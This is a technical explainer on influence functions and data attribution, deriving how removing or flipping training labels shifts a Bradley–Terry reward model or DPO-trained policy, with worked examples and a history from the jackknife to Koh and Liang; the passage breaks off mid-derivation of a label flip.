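# How edits to training data shift a trained model, and what this implies for reward and preference models

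## What does it mean for a trained model to be sensitive to its data?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from the examples in its training data, so changing the examples changes the model. Data attribution is the study of which examples account for a given behaviour and how the model would differ if some of them were missing or changed. Statisticians worked on this problem for decades before anyone studied it in neural networks. It matters for language models because developers train them partly on human judgements, some of which are wrong.

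Suppose a company has collected 100,000 judgements about which of two chatbot answers is better. It has used them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and it plans to train its chatbot to score well. An audit then finds that fifty of the judgements are wrong. How different would the reward model be without them? We can tell very little from their share of the data, which is one in two thousand. Much depends on what the fifty judgements are about and how many others concern the same thing.

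### From a label to a loss

Each data point here is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response an annotator preferred. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how companies collect these comparisons. Annotators often rate the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, and developers then reduce the rating to a binary label before training a reward model. The preferred response only has to be better than the other one, so it may still be incorrect. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, and buyers expect to discard a good part of the early batches because of poor quality, so fifty bad labels would not be unusual.

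To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that turns scores into predicted preferences. The usual rule is one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A preference model is any model that predicts which response people will prefer. One kind is a reward model whose scores are converted into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula. Under this formula, a response has a 0.5 probability of being preferred over one with an equal score, 0.88 if its score is 2 higher and 0.98 if it is 4 higher. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

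Training also needs a loss, a number for each example that is small when the prediction agrees with the label. For a comparison in which the annotator chose A, the loss is

ℓ = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

If A scores 2 higher than B, the loss is 0.13. If the annotator had clicked on B by mistake, the same scores would give a loss of 2.13. Training on that wrong label would do damage by pushing the two scores towards each other, and past each other if nothing opposed it.

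### The training objective and its lowest point

Put all the adjustable numbers in the model into one long vector θ, the parameters, and write zᵢ for the i-th of n training examples. The training objective is the average loss plus a regularisation term:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters, and the positive constant λ sets the strength of the penalty on large parameters. Regularisation discourages extreme parameter values that would fit a handful of examples perfectly. The minimiser θ̂ is the parameter vector at which J is lowest, and for now "the trained model" means the model with parameters θ̂.

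The gradient of a loss, written ∇ℓ, is the vector of its slopes, one for each parameter. At θ̂, the average of the examples' gradients, plus λθ̂ from the regularisation term, is zero. Most of the individual gradients are not zero, so removing an example usually upsets this balance and moves the lowest point.

How far θ̂ moves when an example is removed depends on the curvature of J. With a single parameter, the graph of J is a bowl with θ̂ at the bottom, and the second derivative measures how sharply the sides curve upwards. Removing an example tilts the bowl slightly, which moves the lowest point much further in a shallow bowl than in a steep one. A tilt with slope 0.01 moves the bottom of a parabola by 0.01 if the second derivative is 1, and by 1 if the second derivative is 0.01.

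With many parameters, the bowl can be steep in one direction and almost flat in another. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ̂, and it describes the curvature in every direction. The bowl tends to be steeper in directions that more examples constrain. Regularisation adds λ to the curvature in every direction. The next section derives the influence formula, which extends the tilted bowl to many dimensions.

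All this assumes that the loss has a single minimum. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), a review of the field, ensures this by making the usual assumption that the average loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. A neural network trained end to end does not satisfy this assumption, but a reward model does if its score is a weighted sum of fixed features and λ is positive, because the Bradley–Terry loss is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features.

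### Retraining without an example

The direct way to measure an example's effect is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training again and comparing the two models. The retrained parameters θ̂₋ᵢ minimise J with the i-th loss removed and everything else unchanged, including the factor 1/n and λ. The effect on the parameters is θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) calls the same comparison the "leave-T-out effect" when a whole set T of examples is removed. The company's question has this form, with its fifty bad labels as T.

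A company that already knows which fifty labels it is asking about can simply retrain the model. It takes far more computing to find out which of the 100,000 labels matter most, or whether some other fifty could reverse a ranking the company cares about. Testing each label separately takes 100,000 training runs, which at an hour a run is more than eleven years of computing, and there are about 10^185 different sets of fifty. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes even one-at-a-time retraining as infeasible for large language models. Much smaller models pose the same problem. To get leave-one-out results for a network that reads handwritten digits, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, cut the network to 2,616 parameters and used a tenth of the data because repeated retraining took too much computing.

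Researchers therefore want to estimate the effect of removing data without retraining. Rubinstein and Hopkins want such an estimate to be accurate, quick to compute, and additive, so that the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of the predicted effects of removing its members. Additivity makes it easy to find the fifty labels with the largest predicted effect, because they are the top fifty in a sorted list. But a sum of individual effects can miss the effect of removing similar labels together. If fifty annotators made the same mistake about the same kind of prompt, removing one of their labels may change little because the other forty-nine still influence the model in the same way, while removing all fifty may change a lot.

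Retraining is an imperfect measure of a data edit's effect too, at least for neural networks. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that random initialisation and random batch order can give different models from the same dataset. A company that retrained once without its fifty labels therefore couldn't separate their effect from this random variation. It would do better to train several models with the labels and several without, then compare the two distributions of results. Comparing only the averages can miss an effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues identified training examples that drastically change the distribution of a measurement without necessarily changing its mean. If the objective has a single minimiser and training reaches it, this random variation disappears.

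### A short history, 1972 to 2017

Statisticians were leaving out observations long before they had large models. The jackknife, which Maurice Quenouille developed from 1949 and John Tukey named in 1958, omits each observation in turn, recomputes an estimate, and uses the scatter of the results to judge the estimate's bias and variance. Omitting an observation means setting its weight to zero. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972), a Bell Laboratories memorandum, instead lowers the weight by a small amount ε and takes the limit as ε goes to zero, which turns a comparison of two fits into a derivative.

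The mean of n numbers shows how closely a derivative can approximate the effect of deleting an observation, without recomputing the mean. The derivative of the mean X̄ with respect to the weight on the observation Xᵢ is Xᵢ − X̄, so removing that observation's full weight of 1/n should move the mean by −(Xᵢ − X̄)/n. Actual deletion moves it by −(Xᵢ − X̄)/(n − 1). With a hundred observations, the estimate falls short by one per cent. The shortfall can be larger, and Rubinstein and Hopkins report that influence estimates tend to understate the effect of removals when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more.

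The term "influence curve" comes from Frank Hampel, who studied robust statistics, which seeks estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats "essentially the first derivative of an estimator", with the estimator viewed as a function of the distribution of the data. A single extreme observation can shift an ordinary mean by any amount, but it can shift a trimmed mean, which discards the extremes, only by a limited amount. The influence curve expresses this difference as a formula.

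Regression analysts had a more practical reason to study sensitivity, since they wanted to know which data points most affected their results. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far the fitted coefficients move when one point is removed, relative to their statistical uncertainty. In linear regression, this can be computed exactly from the original fit, without refitting. One of Cook's examples relates American employment from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. The year 1956 fits worst after adjusting for how much each residual should vary, but dropping it has little effect. Dropping 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, moves the coefficients to the edge of their 35% confidence region. An example can therefore fit badly without being influential, and searching for harmful labels by loss alone will miss some. Cook and Weisberg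 (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, extended such diagnostics to groups of cases and tried them on data from a cloud-seeding experiment. The datasets were tiny by later standards; Koh and Liang mention one from the 1980 paper with 24 observations and 10 parameters.

Koh and Liang brought the method into modern machine learning, citing a formula from Cook and Weisberg's 1982 book and adding ways to compute it for models with many parameters. To test its predictions, they trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of digits, then removed the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image, one at a time, retraining after each removal. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. For a small network that had not reached a minimum, the correlation between predicted and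 actual changes was still 0.86.

Another experiment by Koh and Liang shows how sensitive a model can be to a few records. They used a training set of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. It contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving three readmissions among four children. A model trained on the remaining data made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one such child, each of the four remaining training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the prediction as the next most influential patient. Those four records had so much influence because almost nothing else in the training data was relevant to predicting readmission for children.

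Koh and Liang's other experiment was an attack on a classifier that told dogs from fish. It had trained on 1,800 images and got 591 of 600 test images right. They attacked each of those 591 separately. Altering a single training image, too slightly for the eye to notice, flipped the prediction on 57% of them, and altering ten flipped all but one. They observe that the attack pushes the training image in a direction along which the data vary little, and they expect it to get harder as the training set grows. The attack is also a worst case, because an attacker chooses changes for their effect, whereas the errors in fifty careless labels are more or less random. Errors in fifty labels from one confused annotator, however, may follow a pattern.

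### Parameters, predictions and what comes after

"How different would the model be?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can diverge.

Sensitivity can mean how far the parameters move when training example i is removed, written θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂. The mathematics starts with this quantity, but it is of little use to the company on its own, because the parameters can move with the model's behaviour barely changing. For example, if two features of a response nearly always occur together, the model can shift weight from one to the other and score almost every response as before.

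Sensitivity can also mean how much a prediction changes, whether measured by the score of one response, the probability that it beats another, or the loss on a test example. Koh and Liang calculate this change with the chain rule, multiplying the parameter shift by the gradient of the chosen quantity. The choice of quantity matters for reward models because raising all scores by the same amount leaves every preference unchanged. Cook had already distinguished changes in coefficients from changes in predictions in 1977. He showed that when a data point is removed from a linear regression, no prediction changes more, relative to its own uncertainty, than the prediction at that point, so the change there bounds the change everywhere else.

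The company probably cares most about how its chatbot would behave after further training. The chatbot is a policy, a language model that generates responses, and training it against the reward model steers it towards responses that score highly. Those responses may be unlike any in the comparisons, so a change to the reward model can leave its test set results the same and still alter how the policy behaves. Lambert warns that biases in preference data, such as favouring long answers or flattery, pass easily to the final model. So fifty wrong labels that all favour flattery are a different problem from fifty random errors, even if both sets move the parameters equally far.

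Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Write π(A|x) for the probability that the policy gives response A to prompt x, and π₀(A|x) for the same probability under a reference policy, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training. When the annotator chose A over B, the loss is

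ℓ = −log σ( β log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)] ).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with β log[π/π₀] as the score. The positive constant β controls how closely the policy stays to the reference. DPO fits the policy to the labels in a single minimisation, so a wrong label directly affects the policy's parameters. Training with a separate reward model takes two minimisations. A wrong label shifts the reward model in the first, which changes the objective used to train the policy in the second.

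## How does the implicit function theorem give the size of the shift?

A trained model's parameters seldom have an explicit formula. In ordinary linear regression one can write θ̂ directly in terms of the data, but for a Bradley–Terry reward model one has to run an optimiser until the slope of the objective reaches zero. This zero-slope condition is still an equation linking the parameters to the data, so one can use the implicit function theorem to find the derivative of θ̂ with respect to an example's weight without retraining.

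### The theorem and its conditions

The unit circle, x² + y² = 1, is the usual example. Near the top of the circle, each x goes with exactly one nearby y, so the equation defines y as a function of x. Differentiating both sides gives 2x + 2y(dy/dx) = 0, so dy/dx = −x/y, without solving for y. This fails at (1, 0), where the circle is vertical, an x just below 1 goes with two nearby values of y, and the formula divides by zero. The theorem excludes such points by requiring the derivative of the equation with respect to the unknown, here 2y, to be nonzero.

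In training, the unknown is θ, and the quantity that varies is ε, an extra weight on the loss of one example z. The optimiser now minimises J(θ) + εℓ(z, θ), whose gradient is

F(θ, ε) = ∇J(θ) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ).

The original parameters satisfy F(θ̂, 0) = 0. The theorem has two conditions:

- F is continuously differentiable near (θ̂, 0), which holds if the losses have continuous second derivatives.
- The matrix of derivatives of F with respect to θ is invertible at (θ̂, 0). This matrix is the Hessian H.

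If both hold, then for every small enough ε the equation F(θ, ε) = 0 has exactly one solution θ̂(ε) in some neighbourhood of θ̂, and θ̂(ε) is a continuously differentiable function of ε.

The Hessian is not invertible if the objective has no curvature in some direction. This happens, for instance, if two features are always identical and λ = 0, which leaves a line of minimisers. But the Hessian can fail to be invertible even when the minimiser is unique. For example, J(θ) = θ⁴/4 has its only minimum at θ = 0, where its second derivative is zero. Adding the term εθ moves the minimiser to −ε^(1/3). A weight of ε = 0.001 therefore moves it by 0.1, which is a hundred times ε. This ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks to zero, so the minimiser has no derivative with respect to ε at ε = 0.

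The theorem does not require convexity. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) prove a version for training losses that needs only the two conditions above. They also show that if θ̂ is a strict local minimum, so is θ̂(ε) for small enough ε. Their version also covers parameters where the gradient is not zero, as when training stops early, by following the point where the gradient keeps its original value. Convexity does give a reason to expect that retraining will reach θ̂(ε), because a successful optimiser can stop nowhere else on a strictly convex objective. Retraining a deep network may lead to quite different parameters, a difficulty that a later section discusses.

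### Differentiating the condition

Put θ̂(ε) into the stationarity condition:

∇J(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

The left side is zero for every small ε, so its derivative with respect to ε is zero as well. By the chain rule, the first term contributes ∇²J(θ̂(ε)) · dθ̂/dε. The second term is a product, and contributes ∇ℓ(z, θ̂(ε)) + ε∇²ℓ(z, θ̂(ε)) · dθ̂/dε. Collecting terms gives

[∇²J(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇²ℓ(z, θ̂(ε))] · dθ̂/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

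At ε = 0 the bracket is just H. Writing ∇ℓ(z) for the gradient of z's loss at θ̂, and using the fact that H has an inverse,

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

The minus sign means that extra weight on an example moves the parameters in a direction that reduces its loss, provided the curvature is positive. (Some papers drop the sign; Mlodozeniec and colleagues do so because they use ε for the weight taken away from an example.) The factor H⁻¹ divides the gradient by the curvature in each direction. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and the example's gradient is (1, 1). The derivative is then (−0.1, −10). Although the gradient is the same for both parameters, nearly all the movement is in the second, which the rest of the objective barely constrains.

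For any differentiable quantity f(θ), such as the score of a response or the loss on a test example, the chain rule gives

df/dε = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

This is the influence of z on f. If f is the loss on z itself, the influence is −∇ℓ(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z), which cannot be positive when every curvature is positive. Giving an example more weight therefore never raises its own loss, to first order. To rank all 100,000 of the company's comparisons by their influence on f, one can compute H⁻¹∇f(θ̂) only once and then take its dot product with each example's gradient.

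Koh and Liang tested whether the Hessian is worth computing by comparing the full formula with versions that left parts of it out, using a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every 7 in the training set appeared to help the model classify a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. This was an artefact of pixel values never being negative, which means the dot product of two images can't be negative. According to the full formula, many of the training 7s were harmful.

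### Adding, removing, replacing and altering an example

Each training example has weight 1/n in the objective, so adding an example means ε = +1/n and removing one means ε = −1/n. Multiplying the derivative by ε gives the estimated shift.

| Edit | Term added to the objective | Estimated shift in θ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Add z | +(1/n)ℓ(z, θ) | −(1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) |
| Remove z | −(1/n)ℓ(z, θ) | +(1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) |
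| Replace z with z′ | (1/n)[ℓ(z′, θ) − ℓ(z, θ)] | −(1/n)H⁻¹[∇ℓ(z′) − ∇ℓ(z)] |
| Change x to x + δ | as for a replacement | −(1/n)H⁻¹[∇ₓ∇ℓ(z)]δ |

To get the effect on a quantity f, take the dot product of the shift with ∇f(θ̂).

The formula for a replacement follows from the same derivation, with the weight ε moving from z to z′. A label flip is an edit of this kind. Koh and Liang point out that z and z′ need not resemble each other, because it is the weight that varies continuously and not the content. The formula therefore applies to text and to labels, which have no intermediate values. (Their paper has a stray minus sign at the step where they apply this result. The sign in the table is the correct one.)

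If the content is continuous and the change is small, the difference between the two gradients is approximately [∇ₓ∇ℓ(z)]δ. Each entry of the matrix in brackets, a mixed derivative, is the rate at which one component of the gradient changes as one component of x changes. Koh and Liang used this formula to repeatedly adjust training images in their attack on the dog-and-fish classifier.

The last row also follows directly from applying the implicit function theorem with x in place of ε. *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares* (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori, 2025) does this for the objective J used here, to work out how confident to be in a prediction. A prediction should have a wide confidence interval if small changes to the noise in the training responses would move it a lot. The proof takes H to be invertible because θ̂ is a local minimiser, but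 the θ⁴/4 example shows that this does not follow, so invertibility has to be an assumption.

Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021), in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information*, use the same derivative to study privacy in models published with random noise added to their parameters. The more strongly the parameters respond to one person's record, the more accurately an outsider could reconstruct that record from the model. They work out the mixed derivatives for linear and logistic regression. In linear regression with loss ½(θᵀx − y)², raising the target y by a small δ moves the parameters by (1/n)H⁻¹xδ. This shift does not depend on the residual θᵀx − y, whereas the estimated shift from removing the example, (1/n)H⁻¹x(θᵀx − y), is proportional to it. So, to first order, deleting an example that the model fits perfectly has no effect, but a small error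 in its target would move the model as much as if the example were badly fitted.

One detail of bookkeeping matters when comparing these estimates with real retraining. The formulas keep the factor 1/n after an addition or removal, but a typical training program averages over however many examples it receives. With λ = 0 this makes no difference to the minimiser, because multiplying the whole objective by a constant does not move its lowest point. With λ > 0, averaging over n + 1 examples shrinks each example's share while leaving the penalty at full strength. The estimated shift for an addition becomes

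−(1/(n + 1)) H⁻¹[∇ℓ(z) + λθ̂],

and for a removal it is +(1/(n − 1)) H⁻¹[∇ℓ(z) + λθ̂]. Since the average gradient at θ̂ is −λθ̂, the bracket is the example's gradient minus the average gradient. The correction is negligible for an example with a large gradient, but it can dominate for one that the model already fits well. Koh and Liang include the regularisation term in each example's loss, so removing an example also removes its share of the penalty, and their retrained model is the same as under renormalisation.

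### What regularisation guarantees

If every loss is convex, the average loss has no negative curvature in any direction. With the λ that regularisation adds, the curvature is at least λ in every direction, so H is invertible for any positive λ, however small. It also follows that H⁻¹ cannot lengthen a vector by more than a factor of 1/λ, and so the estimated shift is at most

|ε| · ‖∇ℓ(z)‖ / λ.

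The actual shift obeys the same bound. At the old minimiser θ̂, the gradient of the edited objective is ε∇ℓ(z), because the rest of it cancels. At the new minimiser, the gradient is zero. The edited objective still has curvature of at least λ everywhere, since removing one convex loss from the average leaves the others convex. Its gradient therefore changes by at least λ per unit of distance between the two points, which limits how far apart they can be.

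With n = 100,000, a gradient of length 1 and λ = 0.01, removing an example moves the parameters by at most 0.001. If λ is one millionth, the bound is 10, which is too large to be useful for most purposes. This worst-case bound assumes that the penalty is the only constraint on the parameters in every direction.

Small values of λ are common in practice. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, cite a classical result that the λ with the lowest test loss shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of parameters. With such a λ, the factor 1/(nλ) in the bound is about 1/d, so the bound stops improving as the dataset grows, although the real effect of one example keeps falling. They also find that older guarantees about the accuracy of these estimates, which depend on 1/λ³, get worse as n increases, even under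 favourable assumptions.

### Where the error comes from

A dataset of four numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 10, is enough to show how the estimate goes wrong. If the loss is ½(θ − x)², each example has gradient θ − x and second derivative 1.

With λ = 0, the minimiser is the mean, 4, and H = 1. The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing it moves the minimiser by (1/4)(−6) = −1.5. The mean of the remaining numbers is 2, so the actual shift is −2.

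With λ = 1, the minimiser solves (θ − 4) + θ = 0, which gives θ̂ = 2, and now H = 2. The gradient for the number 10 is −8, and the predicted shift is (1/4)(1/2)(−8) = −1. Retraining without the 10, but keeping the factor 1/4, means solving (3/4)θ − 1.5 + θ = 0. The solution is 0.857, a shift of −1.143. The bound from the previous section allows a shift of up to (1/4)(8)/1 = 2. (If the program averaged over three examples instead, the new minimiser would be 1 and the true shift exactly −1. This matches the unadjusted estimate by coincidence, but the renormalised formula also gives −1.)

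The estimate is 25% too small without regularisation and 12.5% too small with it. To see why, let the number 10 have an arbitrary extra weight ε, with λ = 0. The exact shift is

6ε/(1 + ε) = 6ε − 6ε² + 6ε³ − …

The influence formula keeps only the first term, 6ε. At ε = −1/4 the terms are −1.5, −0.375, −0.094 and so on, which add up to −2, so the formula's estimate of −1.5 is off by 0.5. If only a tenth of the number's weight were removed, the exact shift would be −0.1538 and the estimate −0.15, an error of less than 0.004.

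More generally, Mlodozeniec and colleagues write the parameters after a weight change of ε, θ̂(ε), as the old parameters plus ε times the derivative, plus an error of order ε². This requires θ̂(ε) to be smooth enough for a second-order expansion, which continuous third derivatives of the loss guarantee. For a single example, ε is 1/n, so if the number of parameters stays fixed, the shift is of order 1/n and the error is of order 1/n², and doubling the dataset roughly halves the relative error.

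The second-order error has two sources. The edit changes the curvature of the objective, because removing an example also removes its contribution to the curvature. The curvature may also vary with the parameters, so that it changes as they move. Only the first source affects the four numbers, because a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere. After the removal, the curvature of the data term is 3/4, but the formula divides by 1. Replacing one number with another leaves the curvature unchanged, so the formula is exact in that case. For example, replacing the 10 with a second 3 moves the mean from 4 to 2.25, a shift of −1.75, and the formula gives −(1/4)[(4 − 3) − (4 − 10)] = −1.75.

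### The Newton correction

The remedy for the first source of error is to use the Hessian of the edited objective. Newton's method finds a minimum by fitting a quadratic to the objective at the current point and jumping to the quadratic's lowest point. Starting from θ̂, a single step on the edited objective gives

shift ≈ −ε[H + ε∇²ℓ(z)]⁻¹∇ℓ(z),

where ∇²ℓ(z) is the Hessian of z's own loss at θ̂. The only difference from the influence formula is the extra term in the bracket. For the removal of the number 10, the bracket is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 when λ = 0 and 2 − 1/4 = 1.75 when λ = 1. The step is then −1.5/0.75 = −2 in the first case and −2/1.75 = −1.143 in the second, both exact.

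| Removing 10 from 1, 2, 3, 10 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimiser before | 4 | 2 |
| Minimiser after | 2 | 0.857 |
| Actual shift | −2 | −1.143 |
| Influence estimate | −1.5 | −1 |
| Newton step | −2 | −1.143 |

For linear and logistic regression, the correction for one example costs almost nothing. The loss in these models depends on θ only through the weighted sum θᵀx, so its Hessian has the simple form b·xxᵀ. Here b is 1 in linear regression and p(1 − p) in logistic regression, where p is the predicted probability. A standard identity for inverting a matrix after such a change, the Sherman–Morrison formula, reduces the Newton step for a removal to the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where

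h = (b/n) xᵀH⁻¹x.

This h is the example's leverage, the share of the curvature along the example's own direction that comes from the example. In the four-number example, h is 1/4 without regularisation and 1/8 with it, which accounts for the 25% and 12.5% shortfalls. Rubinstein and Hopkins use the same division in their earlier paper on rescaled influence functions.

The plain formula is good enough when an example's leverage is small. The leverages of all n examples add up to at most d, the number of parameters, so the average is at most d/n. A reward model with 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons has an average leverage of 1% or less, and for most comparisons the correction would hardly matter. But a comparison about a subject that no other comparison covers can have a leverage close to 1 if λ is small, and the plain formula would then greatly understate the effect of removing it.

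This problem can arise with mislabelled examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins took a test image of a truck or an automobile, gave it the wrong label and added it to the training set of a logistic regression with 2,048 features and 9,600 examples. They estimated how far removing the image would move the model's output on that image, and repeated this for other images. The plain influence estimates tended to be too small, while the rescaled ones were much closer to the results of retraining. Stronger regularisation brings the plain estimates closer to those results, because a larger λ lowers every example's leverage. On the dog-and-fish images, with 1,800 examples and 2,048 features, they removed groups of examples and found that the plain formula was accurate only under strong regularisation.

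Unless the loss is quadratic, the Newton step is an approximation, because it ignores how the curvature changes as the parameters move. In their paper on accuracy, Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate the remaining error for logistic regression with d normally distributed features, when n is much larger than d². Leaving out logarithmic factors, the error after removing one random example is of order d/n² for the Newton step and d^(3/2)/n² for the influence formula. Both errors are second order in 1/n, as the expansion predicts, but the Newton step's is smaller by a factor of about √d. Rubinstein and Hopkins chose this setting because it lets them prove exact rates, and they do not present it as a model of real data.

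One can also check an estimate without retraining by computing the gradient of the edited objective at the estimated parameters. This gradient would be zero if the estimate were perfect. By the argument behind the regularisation bound, the distance from the estimate to the true new minimiser is at most the gradient's length divided by λ. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a sharper bound for the Newton step, with λ replaced by the smallest curvature in a neighbourhood of the estimate. This helps with logistic losses, which flatten out far from the parameters that best fit the data, so λ may be the only lower limit on the curvature that holds everywhere.

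The Newton step needs a separate inverse Hessian for each set of removed examples, while the influence formula uses one inverse for all of them. The Newton step is also not additive, which matters for edits to many comparisons at once.

### Koh and Liang's test on convex models

Koh and Liang tested the formula on a convex model, a logistic regression that classified images of digits. It had ten classes, 7,840 parameters and a regularisation strength of 0.01. They removed the 500 most influential of the 55,000 training images, one at a time, and plotted the predicted against the actual changes in loss on a test image that the model misclassified. The two matched closely, and Koh and Liang said the same was true for other test images, though they gave no correlation coefficient for the plot.

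These conditions suited the formula well, because the objective was smooth and strictly convex and removing one image changed the data weights by only 1/55,000. Koh and Liang also retrained only for images that the formula had ranked highly, so their plot would not have shown an image whose large effect the formula had missed.

Koh and Liang also tested the formula on a support vector machine, a convex model that doesn't meet the smoothness condition. Its hinge loss is max(0, 1 − s), where s is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the model's confidence. This loss has a kink at s = 1 and is straight on either side, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. When they set the derivatives at the kink to zero and applied the formula anyway, it greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. The Hessian then contained only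 the regularisation term, so the formula ignored how the other training examples limit the shift.

They kept the trained model and computed the influence with a slightly rounded version of the hinge, t·log(1 + e^((1−s)/t)), which approaches the original as t goes to zero. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the original hinge loss was 0.95 with t = 0.001 and 0.91 with t = 0.1.

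## What does the formula say about a reward model trained on comparisons?

The influence formula uses the gradient of the edited example's loss and the Hessian of the whole objective to estimate how far an edit moves a model. Both have short expressions when the reward model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. These features usually come from a language model, which turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the length of this list as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. Developers normally train the whole network rather than just the final layer of weights, so the linear model is a simplification.

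### The gradient and curvature of a comparison

Let φ(x, A) be the features of response A to prompt x, and let its score be r(x, A) = θᵀφ(x, A). For each comparison, let d be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other. The margin, θᵀd, is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The model assigns the recorded label probability p = σ(θᵀd), and the loss is −log p.

The function −log σ(t) has slope −(1 − σ(t)) and second derivative σ(t)(1 − σ(t)). By the chain rule,

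∇ℓ = −(1 − p)d and ∇²ℓ = p(1 − p)ddᵀ.

The matrix ddᵀ has curvature only along d, so a comparison constrains the parameters in one direction and no other. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive the same two expressions on the way to a bound on the error of a fitted reward model. Averaging over the dataset and including the regularisation term gives

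H = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI,

where I is the identity matrix. Adding a comparison therefore shifts θ̂ by about

+(1/n)(1 − p)H⁻¹d,

and removing one shifts it by the same amount in the opposite direction. If two other responses differ in their features by e, adding the comparison changes the gap between their scores by (1/n)(1 − p)eᵀH⁻¹d.

The quantity of interest is often the loss on a test comparison. If that comparison has feature difference e and the model gives its label probability q, the influence of the training comparison on its loss is

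−(1 − p)(1 − q)eᵀH⁻¹d.

A positive value means that extra weight on the training comparison makes the test prediction worse. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply the general form of this expression to the total validation loss of reward models built on large language models.

### Surprising labels and confident predictions

The factor 1 − p is large when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. The table shows how the gradient and curvature factors vary with the margin.

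| Margin θᵀd | p | Gradient factor 1 − p | Curvature factor p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

When the model makes a confident prediction about a comparison, that comparison adds little curvature, whether or not the label agrees. If the label agrees, the gradient is almost zero and removing the label has very little effect, but if the label contradicts the prediction, the gradient is close to d, its largest possible value.

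Surprising labels are common in real preference data. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, and averaged the ten margins for each training pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, which means the models gave the rejected response a higher score on average, even though they had trained on the opposite label. Disagreement between people probably explains much of this. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's annotators.

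Two of their examples show how wide the range is. A comparison about how to study for a test had an average margin of −5.86. In another, the prompt asked for a singer's home address, and a refusal scored 9.16 higher than a response that supplied an address. These margins give gradient factors of 0.997 and about 0.0001. If the two feature differences were equally long, the first gradient would be more than 9,000 times as long as the second.

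Without regularisation, nH is also the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses it to choose which pairs of responses to send to annotators. The most useful pairs differ a lot in their features but have a fairly uncertain outcome. The paper compares a pair with a predictable outcome to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

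*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) extends the calculation to annotators who do not fully attend to the difference between two responses. If the reward gap is multiplied by an attention factor β before it affects the label, one label carries β²q(1 − q) of information about the gap, where q is the probability of the label. This is at most β²/4, so halving an annotator's attention cuts the maximum to a quarter of its previous value.

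### Flipping a label

Now suppose that an auditor reverses a label. The margin for the new label is −θᵀd, and the new loss is −log σ(−θᵀd). Since σ(−t) = e^(−t)σ(t),

−log σ(−θᵀd) = −log σ(θᵀd) + θᵀd.

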